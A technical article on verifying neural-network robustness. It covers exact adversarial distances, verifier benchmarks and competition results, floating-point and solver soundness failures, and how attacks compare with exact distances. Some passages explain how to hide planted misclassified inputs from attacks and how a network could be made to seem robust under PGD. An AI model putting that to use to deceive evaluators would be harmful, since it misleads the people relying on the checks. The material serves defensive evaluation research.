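| Kolter and Wong's certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.52 s |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 4,804 | 546 | 135.74 s |

The adversarially trained network had 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs and took nearly 39 times as long.

The difficulty depends on how tight the bounds are as well as on the number of unstable ReLUs. The count alone doesn't explain it, since 121 unstable ReLUs could in principle produce 2¹²¹ cases. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds for all valid images instead of just the ball, the average number of nodes for the same certified network and images rose from 1.91 to about 650.

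One of the competition's benchmarks, Relusplitter, varies the number of unstable ReLUs on purpose. It rewrites a network so that every input still gives the same output but more of the ReLUs are unstable. A simple way to do this uses the identity

z = t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z).

A ReLU that is always on outputs its input z unchanged, so we can replace it with the two ReLUs on the right. If t lies inside the range of z, both are unstable. The replacement doesn't change the function, and so doesn't change d*, but the verifier may now have to split. On 120 questions about original and rewritten networks, the verifiers α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still decided every case, while NeuralSAT decided 108 and PyRAT decided 94.

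The number of inputs also limits how many cases can occur. With one input, a layer of 300 ReLUs can divide the line into at most 301 linear pieces. With five inputs the maximum is about 20 billion, and with 784 inputs all 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off are possible. A very large network can therefore be manageable if it has few inputs. In the 2026 competition, several tools decided all 32 questions about networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, though many of those parameters were zero.

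A larger radius usually makes more ReLUs unstable, but training can outweigh this effect. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen used certified training to train two wide convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for an L∞ radius of 2/255 and one for 8/255. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, at the radius used in training, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 14.33% of the images at 2/255 and on only 1.32% at 8/255.

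The network trained for 8/255 misclassifies more images, and those need no search. But even among correctly classified images, its timeout rate was about 2%, compared with about 17% for the other network. A plausible explanation is that training for a larger radius keeps more ReLUs stable. It also lowers accuracy, in this case from 85.37% to 57.74%.

Results from Carlini's group fit this pattern. Reluplex finished more than twice as many L∞ searches on the adversarially trained network as on the ordinary one, even though its distances were about four times as large. Both networks had 72 hidden neurons.

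### Why a distance costs more than one check

In the earlier bisection on the two-ReLU network, where d* is 0.2, eight of the nine calls to the verifier had to prove that a ball was safe. The last of these proofs is usually the hardest. In the ball of radius 0.1, the smallest margin is 0.75, so a verifier can prove the ball safe even if it underestimates that margin by almost 0.75. At radius 0.199, the smallest margin is 0.0075, so the error has to be 100 times smaller. More ReLUs may also be unstable in the larger ball.

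Every search strategy requires this proof. Even if we already had the ground-truth example, we would still have to show that no closer input is misclassified. A mixed-integer programme that minimises the distance directly needs only one run, but that run still has to raise the lower bound to d*.

In a fixed-radius test, few inputs are this difficult, because d* is usually well below or well above the chosen radius. But to compute d* itself, a verifier has to solve a borderline case for every input.

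Loosening the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.01 reduces bisection from nine calls to six. The three calls it removes are typically among the hardest, so it usually saves more than a third of the work. In the two-ReLU network, the smallest margin at radius 0.19 is 0.075, ten times the margin at 0.199.

### How many distances remain unknown

Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only some cases. Carlini and colleagues ran 360 searches, but 171 didn't finish, and nearly half of those were L1 searches on the ordinary network.

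Marro and Lombardi did much better with MIPVerify, but they still had no proven minimum for about 12% of their MNIST cases and 16% of their CIFAR-10 cases. Their runs averaged slightly over one core-hour per case. At that rate, trying to find the distances for all 10,000 MNIST test images on one small network would take about 11,000 core-hours, or about a week on a 64-core machine.

These cases might be solvable with more time, but nobody can predict whether a given image needs another hour or longer than anyone is willing to wait.

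### What verifiers can decide in 2026

The competition's questions about image classifiers typically concern whether any input within a fixed radius is misclassified. The results therefore show progress in complete verification but don't measure the distance to the nearest misclassified input. In 2026, α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the regular track, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

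The table gives the best result for some of the benchmarks. Time limits are averages per question.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 ReLUs | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |
| Residual network for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 178 of 200 |
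| Fully connected, 7 layers of 250 ReLUs | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

The first row, for the collision-avoidance networks, shows the most progress. Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours to prove a single property of these networks. α,β-CROWN now often takes about two seconds per question, though on a modern graphics processor.

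α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 cases safe, but this result is less impressive than the network's size suggests. Some cases allowed changes to just one pixel, others to all 150,528. The result doesn't show that d* can be computed for VGG-16, because that would require proofs right up to the decision boundary.

Even tiny transformers are hard to verify. The two in the competition have two or three layers, and their designers simplified them because full-sized ones are too difficult. The radius is only 1/255. The designers also removed the easy images, so the share of cases decided would be higher on a random sample. The last row omits the tool ACT, which reported all 200 cases safe. The competition accepts such a claim unless another tool produces a counterexample, and it penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks.

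*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists the same VGG-16 network and two transformers, but in an extended track for benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams had voted to include. Both benchmarks were in the regular track a year later. So more teams now attempt these networks, which are no larger than before.

For some kinds of network, verifiers can find adversarial examples but can't prove that none exist. One example is binarised traffic-sign networks, whose activations jump between −1 and 1. α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples in 36 of the 45 cases tested on these networks, but no tool proved any case safe, so the other nine remain open.

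Timeouts also occur on networks trained to be easy to certify. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six such networks, and 2,994 of the 60,000 checks reached the limit of 1,000 seconds. He then chose 60 of the checks for the competition, most of them hard. With an average limit of six minutes per check, α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60, compared with 42 when the limit was 1,000 seconds.

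The unfinished checks make it difficult to compare networks. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% of the test images for Kaulen's narrower network and timed out on another 6.58%, so the network's true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. For the wider network, it certified 60.28% and timed out on another 14.33%, which gives a range of 60.28% to 74.61%. Because the ranges overlap, it is still unclear which network is more robust. The unfinished checks alone took 24 days of computing time.

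## When can a ground-truth distance be wrong or misleading?

Even a search that finishes can return a wrong distance. The distance is too small if the network doesn't actually misclassify the example returned with it, and too large if the proof wrongly rules out a nearer example. A correct distance can also mislead if readers take it as the answer to a broader question than the verifier was given.

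Anyone can catch a distance that is too small by running the network on the example, checking the label and measuring how far the example is from the original. A distance that is too large is harder to catch, because the error is in the proof that no closer misclassified input exists.

### Tolerance

The distances that Carlini and colleagues reported may exceed the true ones by up to 0.001, because they stopped each search once it had narrowed the distance to within that margin. On the 38 L∞ cases they solved for their ordinary network, the reported distance averaged 0.038, so the tolerance is about 2.6% of the average. The Carlini–Wagner attack averaged 0.042 on the same cases. Going by these averages, the attack overshoots by 10.5% if the true average is 0.038 and by 13.5% if it is 0.037. For an input with a distance of 0.01, the tolerance would be 10%. The tolerance hardly matters under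 L1, where distances are much larger.

The tolerance is also finer than the steps in most image files. An 8-bit file has 256 grey levels, spaced 1/255 or about 0.0039 apart. Suppose d* is exactly 0.038 under L∞. The nearest misclassified input probably has pixel values between grey levels, so no 8-bit file can store it. The distance between two such files is a whole number of levels, and nine levels come to 0.035, which is inside the safe ball. The nearest misclassified file is therefore at least ten levels, or 0.039, away. It may be farther, because rounding the example's pixels can push it back across the decision boundary. So d* is a valid lower limit for 8-bit files, but an attacker limited to them may need a larger change.

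Tolerances can also let two verifiers give opposite answers that both pass. In the two-ReLU network, no input within 0.199 of 0.5 is misclassified, but a checker that accepts inputs up to 0.002 outside that ball would count 0.2995 as a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes this flaw in the rules of earlier years. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to lie exactly within the permitted inputs. If its output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

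An output tolerance can change the distance more when the margin's slope is shallow. In the two-ReLU network, the margin falls by 7.5 per unit near 0.3, so it drops below 0.0001 only about 0.000013 before the boundary. If the slope were 0.01, the same output tolerance could shift the distance by 0.01, ten times the distance tolerance that Carlini's group allowed.

### A proof about a slightly different network

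A verifier usually treats the network as a function computed in exact real arithmetic. When the network runs, the computer uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and rounds after every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 0 when computed from left to right, because the first sum needs one more binary digit than the format has. If the subtraction is done first, the result is 1.

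Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can make a proof false for the network as it actually runs. They used MIPVerify to certify images for one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 network, and ran each network in five ways that are mathematically equivalent but round differently. In 82 of 320 cases, they found an image inside the certified ball that the network misclassified. CIFAR-10 accounted for 66 of the 82, and each of the five ways of running the network failed at least once.

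These images were atypical because Jia and Rinard chose ones for which MIPVerify's proof only just held, with the smallest margin in the ball barely above zero. But a search for d* always ends at such a borderline case, so every ground-truth distance is slightly uncertain for the network as it actually runs.

The uncertainty from rounding is usually tiny. If rounding changes the margin by a millionth and the slope is 7.5, the boundary moves by little more than a ten-millionth, which makes no difference when measuring an attack that overshoots by 10%. But Jia and Rinard argue that a proof for radius 0.1 doesn't guarantee that even 0.09999 is safe, because the discrepancy can be much larger on some networks, especially those built to mislead the verifier.

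A loose certificate is less exposed to rounding errors because an incomplete verifier stops certifying before it reaches the decision boundary, which leaves some room for them. Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, an incomplete verifier. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the 32 borderline versions, while MIPVerify certified all 64.

Doing the proof in exact arithmetic doesn't solve the problem, because the proof still concerns the exact network, which nobody runs (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025). *No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes theoretical soundness, where a verifier's proofs hold for the exact network, from practical soundness, where they hold for the network as deployed. The paper proves that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness, and every verifier it tested failed on networks designed to behave differently once deployed.

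Parallel hardware may also add numbers in a different order each time, so an input very close to the boundary could get one label on one run and another on the next. Szász and colleagues therefore treat the output as the set of all results that can occur. Under that definition, d* would be the distance to the nearest input that the network could misclassify on some run.

There are remedies, but each has drawbacks. Jia and Rinard consider exact solvers, but these would be slow and would need an equally exact implementation of the network, which they had not found in any deep-learning library. Another option is to round every bound in the safe direction, but the verifier must then model the deployed network's arithmetic, and switching to a faster algorithm or a less precise chip can invalidate the result. A third is to restrict weights and activations to coarse steps so that every machine gets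 the same answer and the proof matches the deployed network. However, this changes the network, and binarised networks, the extreme form, were among those for which no tool in the 2026 competition could prove any instance.

Floating-point error is a minor concern when comparing attacks on ordinary research networks, but a serious one when someone relies on a certificate for safety, especially if the network came from an untrusted source.

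### Faults in the verifier

Verifiers can also have bugs. Jia and Rinard note that other researchers had seen both Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally give wrong results on large benchmarks. Carlini's group used Reluplex to compute its ground truths, and Marro and Lombardi used MIPVerify.

A false proof can go unnoticed for a long time. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proving every case in a set of questions about vision transformers. No other tool had a counterexample to any of them, so nothing contradicted the claim. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the claim later turned out to be wrong because of a problem with an external solver.

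Zhou and colleagues built a test for this kind of fault. They trained networks to misclassify inputs they had chosen in advance, so they knew that any proof of safety around those inputs had to be false. The hard part was hiding the inputs from attacks, because most verifiers run a quick attack first and, if it succeeds, never try to construct a proof.

The training therefore had two aims. One part of the loss trained the network to misclassify each planted input by a small margin, because a large margin would have made the input easier to find. The other part was adversarial training, which removed misclassified inputs that an attack could reach. The two aims conflicted, and training on each new attack result tended to undo earlier progress, so the team trained on the results of the latest 300 rounds together.

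The team planted ten examples in each of 26 small networks, then discarded any that AutoAttack or a long run of PGD with 1,000 restarts could find, which left 206 of the 260. On two networks where they measured the distance, the planted inputs were on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 from a correctly classified input under L∞, although the balls had radii of 0.5 and 0.2. The benchmark also contains ordinary cases with nothing planted, so a developer can't pass by assuming every case is unsafe.

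| Verifier | False proofs among the 206 cases | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on ReLUs | 10 | two with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on ReLUs | 10 | the same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | one with tanh activations, two transformers |
| PyRAT | 0 | none |

Zhou and colleagues traced the errors in the first two rows to a single mistake in a library that both verifiers use. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its mean, and the library treated neighbouring windows as if they never overlapped. The developers have since fixed the mistake. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi.

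None of the verifiers gave a false proof for the ordinary convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks, the kind that ground-truth studies mostly use. This is reassuring, but planted examples can only reveal faults that affect them.

The shared library also shows that two verifiers can agree because they have the same bug. Agreement is better evidence when the methods have little in common, as with GeoCert and mixed-integer programming.

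A version of SoundnessBench has since become part of the annual competition. In 2026 it had 60 questions about newly trained networks. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, proved 14 cases safe and received one penalty. NeuralSAT received eight penalties. A penalty doesn't always mean a false proof, because the competition also gives one for a missing counterexample.

Over the whole regular track, α,β-CROWN had only that one penalty, and Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. NeuralSAT had 94, of which 86 came from a single benchmark on text classifiers. These counts probably understate the number of false proofs, since a false proof usually goes unpenalised unless another tool refutes it.

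They also depend on which counterexamples the organisers accept. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another because of rounding. When the organisers allowed an error of a millionth when checking counterexamples, the number of incorrect results rose from 55 to 437 for the tool SobolBox, from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV. Some of the additional proofs counted as incorrect may be valid for the exact network.

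### Proofs that another program can check

The verifier can produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check, so we don't have to trust the verifier itself. For example, to prove that the two-ReLU network misclassifies nothing within 0.15 of 0.5 (x between 0.35 and 0.65), the verifier splits the problem at 0.45 and gives one multiplier for each case.

| Case | If the network misclassified x | Limit on x, times the multiplier | Together |
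|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0.45 | 2.25 ≤ 2.5x | 2.5x ≤ 2.5 × 0.65 = 1.625 | 2.25 ≤ 1.625, false |
| x ≤ 0.45 | 7.5x ≤ 2.25 | 7.5x ≥ 7.5 × 0.35 = 2.625 | 2.625 ≤ 2.25, false |

The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover the whole ball and that each leads to a contradiction, which it can do with exact fractions. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split or found the multipliers 2.5 and 7.5. If an error in the verifier's search produces a false proof, the proof fails the check.

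Proof checking has limits. The checker must derive the inequalities directly from the network file, because if it took them from the verifier, a mistake such as the one about pooling windows could affect both. A proof with millions of cases takes a long time to store and check. Even a checked proof applies to the network in exact arithmetic, which can behave differently from the deployed network.

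Zhou and colleagues also note that existing proof production is tied to a particular verifier and can't test the others. The organisers of the 2026 competition name proofs for every claim of safety as a long-term goal, but don't require them yet. As far as their papers indicate, neither Carlini's group nor Marro and Lombardi published such proofs with their distances, so readers have to trust the solver.

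### Refutation by a closer example

A much easier check can disprove a claimed minimum but can't prove it. If any attack finds a misclassified input closer than that minimum, the claim is false. It doesn't matter how the attack works or who runs it, and the result is easy to confirm.

A new adversarial example refutes a reported distance only if it is closer to the original input by more than the tolerance. If the reported distance is 0.038 and the tolerance is 0.001, an example at 0.036 refutes it, but one at 0.0375 does not. The norm, the network and the permitted pixel values must also be the same. If the example is misclassified only when the network is run in one particular way, the cause may be a rounding error rather than a false proof.

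As long as a network is available, anyone can test its published distances by searching for closer adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues invited others to try new attacks on their examples, and Marro and Lombardi released their networks with both the exact and the attack results. On average, the best of Marro and Lombardi's seven attacks gave distances a few per cent above the exact ones. This is consistent with the exact distances being correct, but the average could hide individual cases in which an attack found a closer example.

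When attacks fail to find a closer adversarial example, that is only weak evidence that the ground-truth distance is correct. Attacks failed to find the 206 planted examples even with far more steps than most researchers would run, so if a verifier had missed one of them, it would have reported too large a distance and the attacks would not have exposed the error. A sensible routine is to run the example on the deployed network, try several strong attacks inside the claimed ball, and repeat a sample of the proofs with a second verifier that shares as little code as possible with the first.

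### One network, one input, one norm

Even a distance that has passed every check applies only to one network, one input and one norm. Retraining the network, or storing its weights with fewer digits, produces a different function with its own distances.

Averages over several inputs can mislead too, because verifiers tend to solve the cases where the adversarial example is closer. On the ordinary network tested by Carlini's group, the attack distance under L1 averaged 1.94 in the six solved cases and 7.55 across all 90. The average ground-truth distance over solved cases therefore probably understates the average for the whole sample.

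Robustness under one norm need not carry over to another. The second network in the study by Carlini's group was trained against L∞ changes. Over all 90 searches, including unfinished ones, the average L∞ distance more than tripled, from 0.061 on the ordinary network to 0.203 on this one, but the average L1 distance rose only from 7.49 to 8.13. Someone who had seen only the L∞ result would have expected a much larger L1 increase. The real L1 increase may be larger than these averages show, because most of the ordinary network's L1 figures are unproven upper limits.

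The norm also measures visibility poorly. Making every pixel of an MNIST digit lighter by 0.1, an L2 change of 2.8, leaves the digit legible. Filling the gap at the top of a 4 with ten white pixels is a change of nearly the same size, about 3.2, but the result may well be a 9, in which case classifying it as a 9 would be correct.

A larger d* is not always better. Under L∞, a grey image with every pixel at 0.5 lies within 0.5 of every other image. The network gives that grey image some label, so d* can't exceed 0.5 for any image with a different label. To come close to this limit on an image of a 7, a network would have to keep classifying it as a 7 when hardly anything of the digit was left.

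Many harmless changes to an image are large by these distance measures. If a digit moves one pixel to the left, some pixels along its edges switch between black and white, which is an L∞ change close to 1. A certificate for an L∞ radius of 0.165 implies nothing about whether the network still recognises the shifted digit, and an attacker can shift it.

Carlini and colleagues, who compute exact distances, call the choice of distance "a difficult question" and say they use L∞ and L1 for consistency with earlier work. Marro and Lombardi, who also compute exact distances, describe their definition as "a simplification compared to human perception" but say it is adequate when the permitted change is small enough.

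Verifiers can handle some other kinds of change, such as slanting a digit. For one benchmark in the 2026 competition, the designers trained a second network to produce slanted versions of an image and joined it to the classifier, so the verifier searches over slant settings instead of pixels. Six tools decided all 72 cases. But their proofs cover only images the second network can produce, which may not include every way a person could slant a digit.

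Another benchmark concerns small movements of a camera in a room. It takes the lowest and highest value each pixel reaches during the movement and lets all pixels vary independently between those limits. Three tools decided 99 of the 100 cases, but the permitted movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. The limits also admit images that no camera position would produce. A proof of safety therefore covers the real movement, but a counterexample may be one of these impossible images.

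Using a norm is reasonable even if it is a narrow measure of similarity, because a verifier can only prove something about a set of inputs that it can describe exactly. The condition that no pixel differs by more than 0.1 can be written as a short list of linear constraints, but there is no known formula for whether two pictures look the same to a person. Researchers could train a model to judge similarity and so address this broader question, but the proof would then be only as good as that model.

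The reply seems convincing for measuring attacks. The attack and the verifier both search for the nearest misclassified input under the chosen norm, so the overshoot is meaningful even if the norm has little to do with human vision. The reply is less convincing for evaluating a defence. A proof that L∞ distances have grown is good evidence that the defence works against L∞ attacks, but people who deploy the network also need to know about the shifts, slants and erased strokes that an attacker might use instead.

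## How close do attacks come to the true distance?

On small networks where a solver has found the nearest misclassified input, a good pool of attacks overestimates the true distance by a few per cent on average. Single attacks do worse, overestimating it by more than 50 per cent on some inputs. An attack run at one fixed radius can also fail on a large share of the inputs that do have a misclassified input within that radius, so how good an attack looks depends partly on which score researchers use.

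### Four scores

Suppose a solver has found d* for three images, and two attacks have returned these distances (the numbers are invented):

| | d* | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Image 2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Image 3 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The average overshoot is 10% for attack 1 and 6.7% for attack 2. A related score is the share of images on which the attack distance is within one grey level (1/255) of d*. Attack 2 comes that close on two of the three images, and attack 1 on none.

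Each attack's miss rate depends on the radius. At a radius of 0.21, only the first two images have an adversarial example in range. Attack 1 misses one of them, and attack 2 finds both. At 0.34, all three images have one in range. Attack 1 finds all three, and attack 2 misses one.

The last score is predictability, which researchers measure with R², the share of the variation in the true distances that a straight-line formula can reproduce from the attack distances. Attack 1 has an R² of 1 because dividing its distances by 1.1 always gives d*. Attack 2 has an R² of 0.98, even though its distance is off by 20% on one image in three.

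"Average overshoot" can mean the average of each image's overshoot, or how far the average attack distance exceeds the average d*. Suppose an attack returns a distance of 0.02 for an image whose d* is 0.01, and 0.19 for an image whose d* is 0.19. The overshoots are 100% and 0%, which average 50%, but the average attack distance is 0.105, only 5% above the average d* of 0.10. The results differ because the first method weights every image equally, while the second gives more weight to images with a larger d*.

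Some papers also state the gap as a share of the attack distance. If the attack distance is 0.02 and the true distance is 0.01, this gives a reduction of 50%, although the overshoot is 100%. A reduction of r corresponds to an overshoot of r/(1 − r).

### One attack, ten digits

Carlini and colleagues tested the Carlini–Wagner attack on their ten MNIST digits, with nine target labels for each. The table covers only the Reluplex searches that finished. Both gaps are reductions. The first is calculated from the two average distances, and the second is the average of the individual gaps that Carlini's group reported.

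| Network and distance | Searches finished | Average attack distance | Average true distance | Gap between averages | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 10.8% | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 1.2% | 6.3% |

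Rounding of the distances could explain the difference between the last two columns in the first row, but not in the L1 rows. In those rows, the attack must have done worst, in relative terms, on targets with nearby adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues set the second row aside because only six searches finished.

The paper doesn't define the percentages, but they seem to be reductions. Reductions of 6.3% and 11.6% convert to overshoots of about 6.7% and 13.1%, close to the paper's conclusion that the attack is "within 6.6% to 13% of optimal". Converting average reductions gives only a minimum for the average overshoot, because large reductions correspond to disproportionately large overshoots.

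Carlini and colleagues conclude that iterative attacks are nearly optimal on this network. They also see support for a hypothesis from Madry's group that gradient-based attacks are "universal", which would justify basing adversarial training on them.

In many individual cases, however, the true distance was 30% or 40% lower than the attack distance, so the attack overshot by 43% or 67%. If the attack did poorly on an image for one target label, it often did poorly for other targets too. On the adversarially trained network under L∞, the true distances for the digit 9 were between 21% and 47% lower than the attack distances. If that range covers all nine targets, even the nearest of the nine attack results overshoots d* by at least 27%.

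### Why a good attack sometimes fails badly

An attack can find the exact distance on most inputs and be far off on the rest, as the two-ReLU network from the first section shows. Its boundaries are at 0.3 and 0.9, and a downhill search goes to the farther one only from inputs between 0.45 and 0.6. The distance it finds exceeds the true distance by 100% at 0.5 and by almost 200% just above 0.45.

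If the correctly classified inputs are spread evenly, the attack overshoots the true distance by 19% on average, although three-quarters of the inputs have no overshoot. Comparing the average attack distance (0.1875) with the average true distance (0.15) gives an overshoot of 25%.

Carlini and colleagues traced their largest gaps to the same cause, a descent that starts in the wrong direction. They report that taking random steps before the descent didn't help much. It would help in the two-ReLU network, because there are only two directions and one of them is right. In an image with 784 pixels, a random step is nearly at right angles to the direction of the nearest adversarial example. It typically moves the image closer to or further from that example, with equal probability, by only about 1/28 of the step's L2 length.

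The failures may occur together because all nine searches begin by trying to lower the correct label's score. That label has the highest score at the original image, so the attack's penalty there is its score minus the target's score. If the easiest way to lower the correct label's score leads away from the nearest examples, it can send most of the searches in the wrong direction at once.

### Misses at a fixed radius

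Tjeng and colleagues ran both PGD and MIPVerify on the whole MNIST test set. They used four networks with the same architecture, each trained with Kolter and Wong's method for a different L∞ radius and tested at that radius. MIPVerify determined whether each image had an adversarial example within the radius, so the exact error under attack is known. The miss rates below, calculated from their figures, show how often PGD failed to find an adversarial example that existed.

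| Radius | Error without attack | Error under PGD | True error | PGD's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The miss rate excludes images that the network gets wrong without any attack. At radius 0.4, another 22.85% of the test set has an adversarial example in range. PGD found one for 13.09% of the test set, or 57% of these images. More than half of the true error comes from images that needed no attack, so dividing the error under PGD (39.22%) by the true error (48.98%) would overstate PGD's success rate as 80%.

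Each row describes a different network, so the table alone can't show that a larger radius causes more misses. Tjeng and colleagues therefore also grouped the images by d* in steps of 0.01. PGD nearly always succeeded when d* was small, and its success rate fell sharply as d* approached the radius. At the same small d*, it succeeded more often on networks trained for smaller radii.

They explain that PGD started from one random point in the ball and succeeded only if descent from that point led to a misclassified input. When d* is just below the radius, only a small part of the ball is likely to be misclassified, and probably few starting points lead there. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the test radius. The network would then appear robust under PGD although it wasn't.

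With more starting points, PGD would have found some of the examples it missed. If PGD reaches a misclassified input from a share p of the starting points in the ball, n random starts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. In the two-ReLU network with the input 0.5 and a radius of 0.25, p is 0.4, so ten starts all fail 0.6% of the time. But if p is 0.001, a thousand starts all fail 37% of the time.

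Other attacks have found examples that heavy use of PGD missed. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compares upper bounds on robust accuracy under L2. For an MNIST network adversarially trained against L∞ changes, the bound from PGD was more than 22 percentage points higher than the bound from the paper's own attack. That attack may also miss examples, so PGD's true miss rate could be higher.

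Zhang, Wang and colleagues adapted the search method of complete verifiers in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (2022). Their BaB-Attack searches over combinations of on and off ReLUs instead of moving the input along a gradient, and it starts from the results of attacks that need less computation. They tested it on hard cases. In a talk on the method, Zhang defined these as cases that no verifier could prove safe and on which both AutoAttack and PGD had failed. PGD had used 500 restarts of 1,000 steps each. BaB-Attack still found adversarial examples for some of these cases.

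### What a pool of attacks adds

The largest comparison with exact distances is the MIPVerify experiment by Marro and Lombardi. For each dataset, they trained three architectures in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and adversarial training combined with a method that keeps more ReLUs stable. The networks have between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters.

Marro and Lombardi modified the attacks where necessary so that each returned the nearest adversarial example it had found. They ran PGD and the closely related basic iterative method separately. The table gives the gap between the average attack distance and the average d*, as a share of d*, averaged over the nine networks.

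| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel's boundary attack | 18.5% | 509% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| Nearest result of all seven | 4.09% | 2.21% |

DeepFool is the most accurate attack on CIFAR-10 but only fifth of seven on MNIST. Taking the nearest result from all seven attacks for each image gets much closer to the true distance d* than any single attack does, because the attacks fail on different images.

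The 509% overshoot probably reflects a poor choice of settings. Under the "strong" settings, meant to find the nearest examples regardless of computing time, Brendel's attack on CIFAR-10 took 5,000 very small steps. With 200 steps and a learning rate 100 times as large, the overshoot fell to 51%. The attack starts from a distant misclassified image, so very small steps may never bring it close to the original.

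Yet Brendel's attack contributes the most to the MNIST pool. Removing it raises the pool's overshoot from 4.09% to 6.76%, while removing any other single attack raises the overshoot to at most 4.65%. The two-ReLU network shows how a weak attack can be so useful. Suppose one attack goes downhill from the original input, and the other starts from the misclassified input 0.1 and moves towards the original until it reaches the boundary at 0.3.

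| Input | d* | Downhill search | Search from 0.1 | Nearer of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The second attack overshoots the true distance by 200% on average, compared with 50% for the first, but taking the smaller of their two distances for each input gives the true distance in both cases. A second downhill search might have been more accurate on its own without improving on the first attack's results.

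The choice of attacks matters more than their number. On MNIST, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and Brendel's attack together overshoot the true distance by 4.71%. Adding DeepFool and the basic iterative method reduces the overshoot to 4.09%, and adding the fast gradient sign method and random noise has no measurable effect. On CIFAR-10, removing DeepFool from the pool of attacks raises the overshoot from 2.21% to 4.02%, and removing Carlini–Wagner instead raises it to 3.83%.

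More computation made little difference. Marro and Lombardi ran the same attacks with faster settings, which took about eight hours on a six-core desktop computer with an ordinary graphics card. The pool's overshoot was 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10, where it was slightly lower than with the strong settings.

The pool came within 1/255 of d* for 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST, the share was at least 97% for each of the three ordinary networks but between 49% and 81% for the adversarially trained ones. Part of this difference arises because adversarial training increases the distances, so the same percentage overshoot is a larger absolute error.

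The percentage overshoot was also higher after adversarial training, for all six architectures:

| Architecture | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1.51% | 2.48% |
| MNIST B | 3.38% | 4.34% |
| MNIST C | 4.52% | 8.76% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 1.62% | 4.42% |
| CIFAR-10 B | 1.44% | 3.17% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2.11% | 3.10% |

When used to compare defences, the pool of attacks is slightly biased in favour of the defended network each time. In the worst case, MNIST C, it would overstate by about 4% the factor by which adversarial training increases the average distance. This is good evidence that pools can fairly compare ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but little evidence that they can do so for defences that disrupt the attacks themselves.

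### Correcting a consistent overshoot

Marro and Lombardi argue that an attack can be useful without coming close to d*, provided that its error is predictable. If an attack always overestimates the distance by 10%, dividing its result by 1.1 gives the exact distance. They had in mind a defence called Counter-Attack, which attacks each incoming input and flags it if an adversarial example lies within a chosen radius. The defence needs only the distance to the decision boundary.

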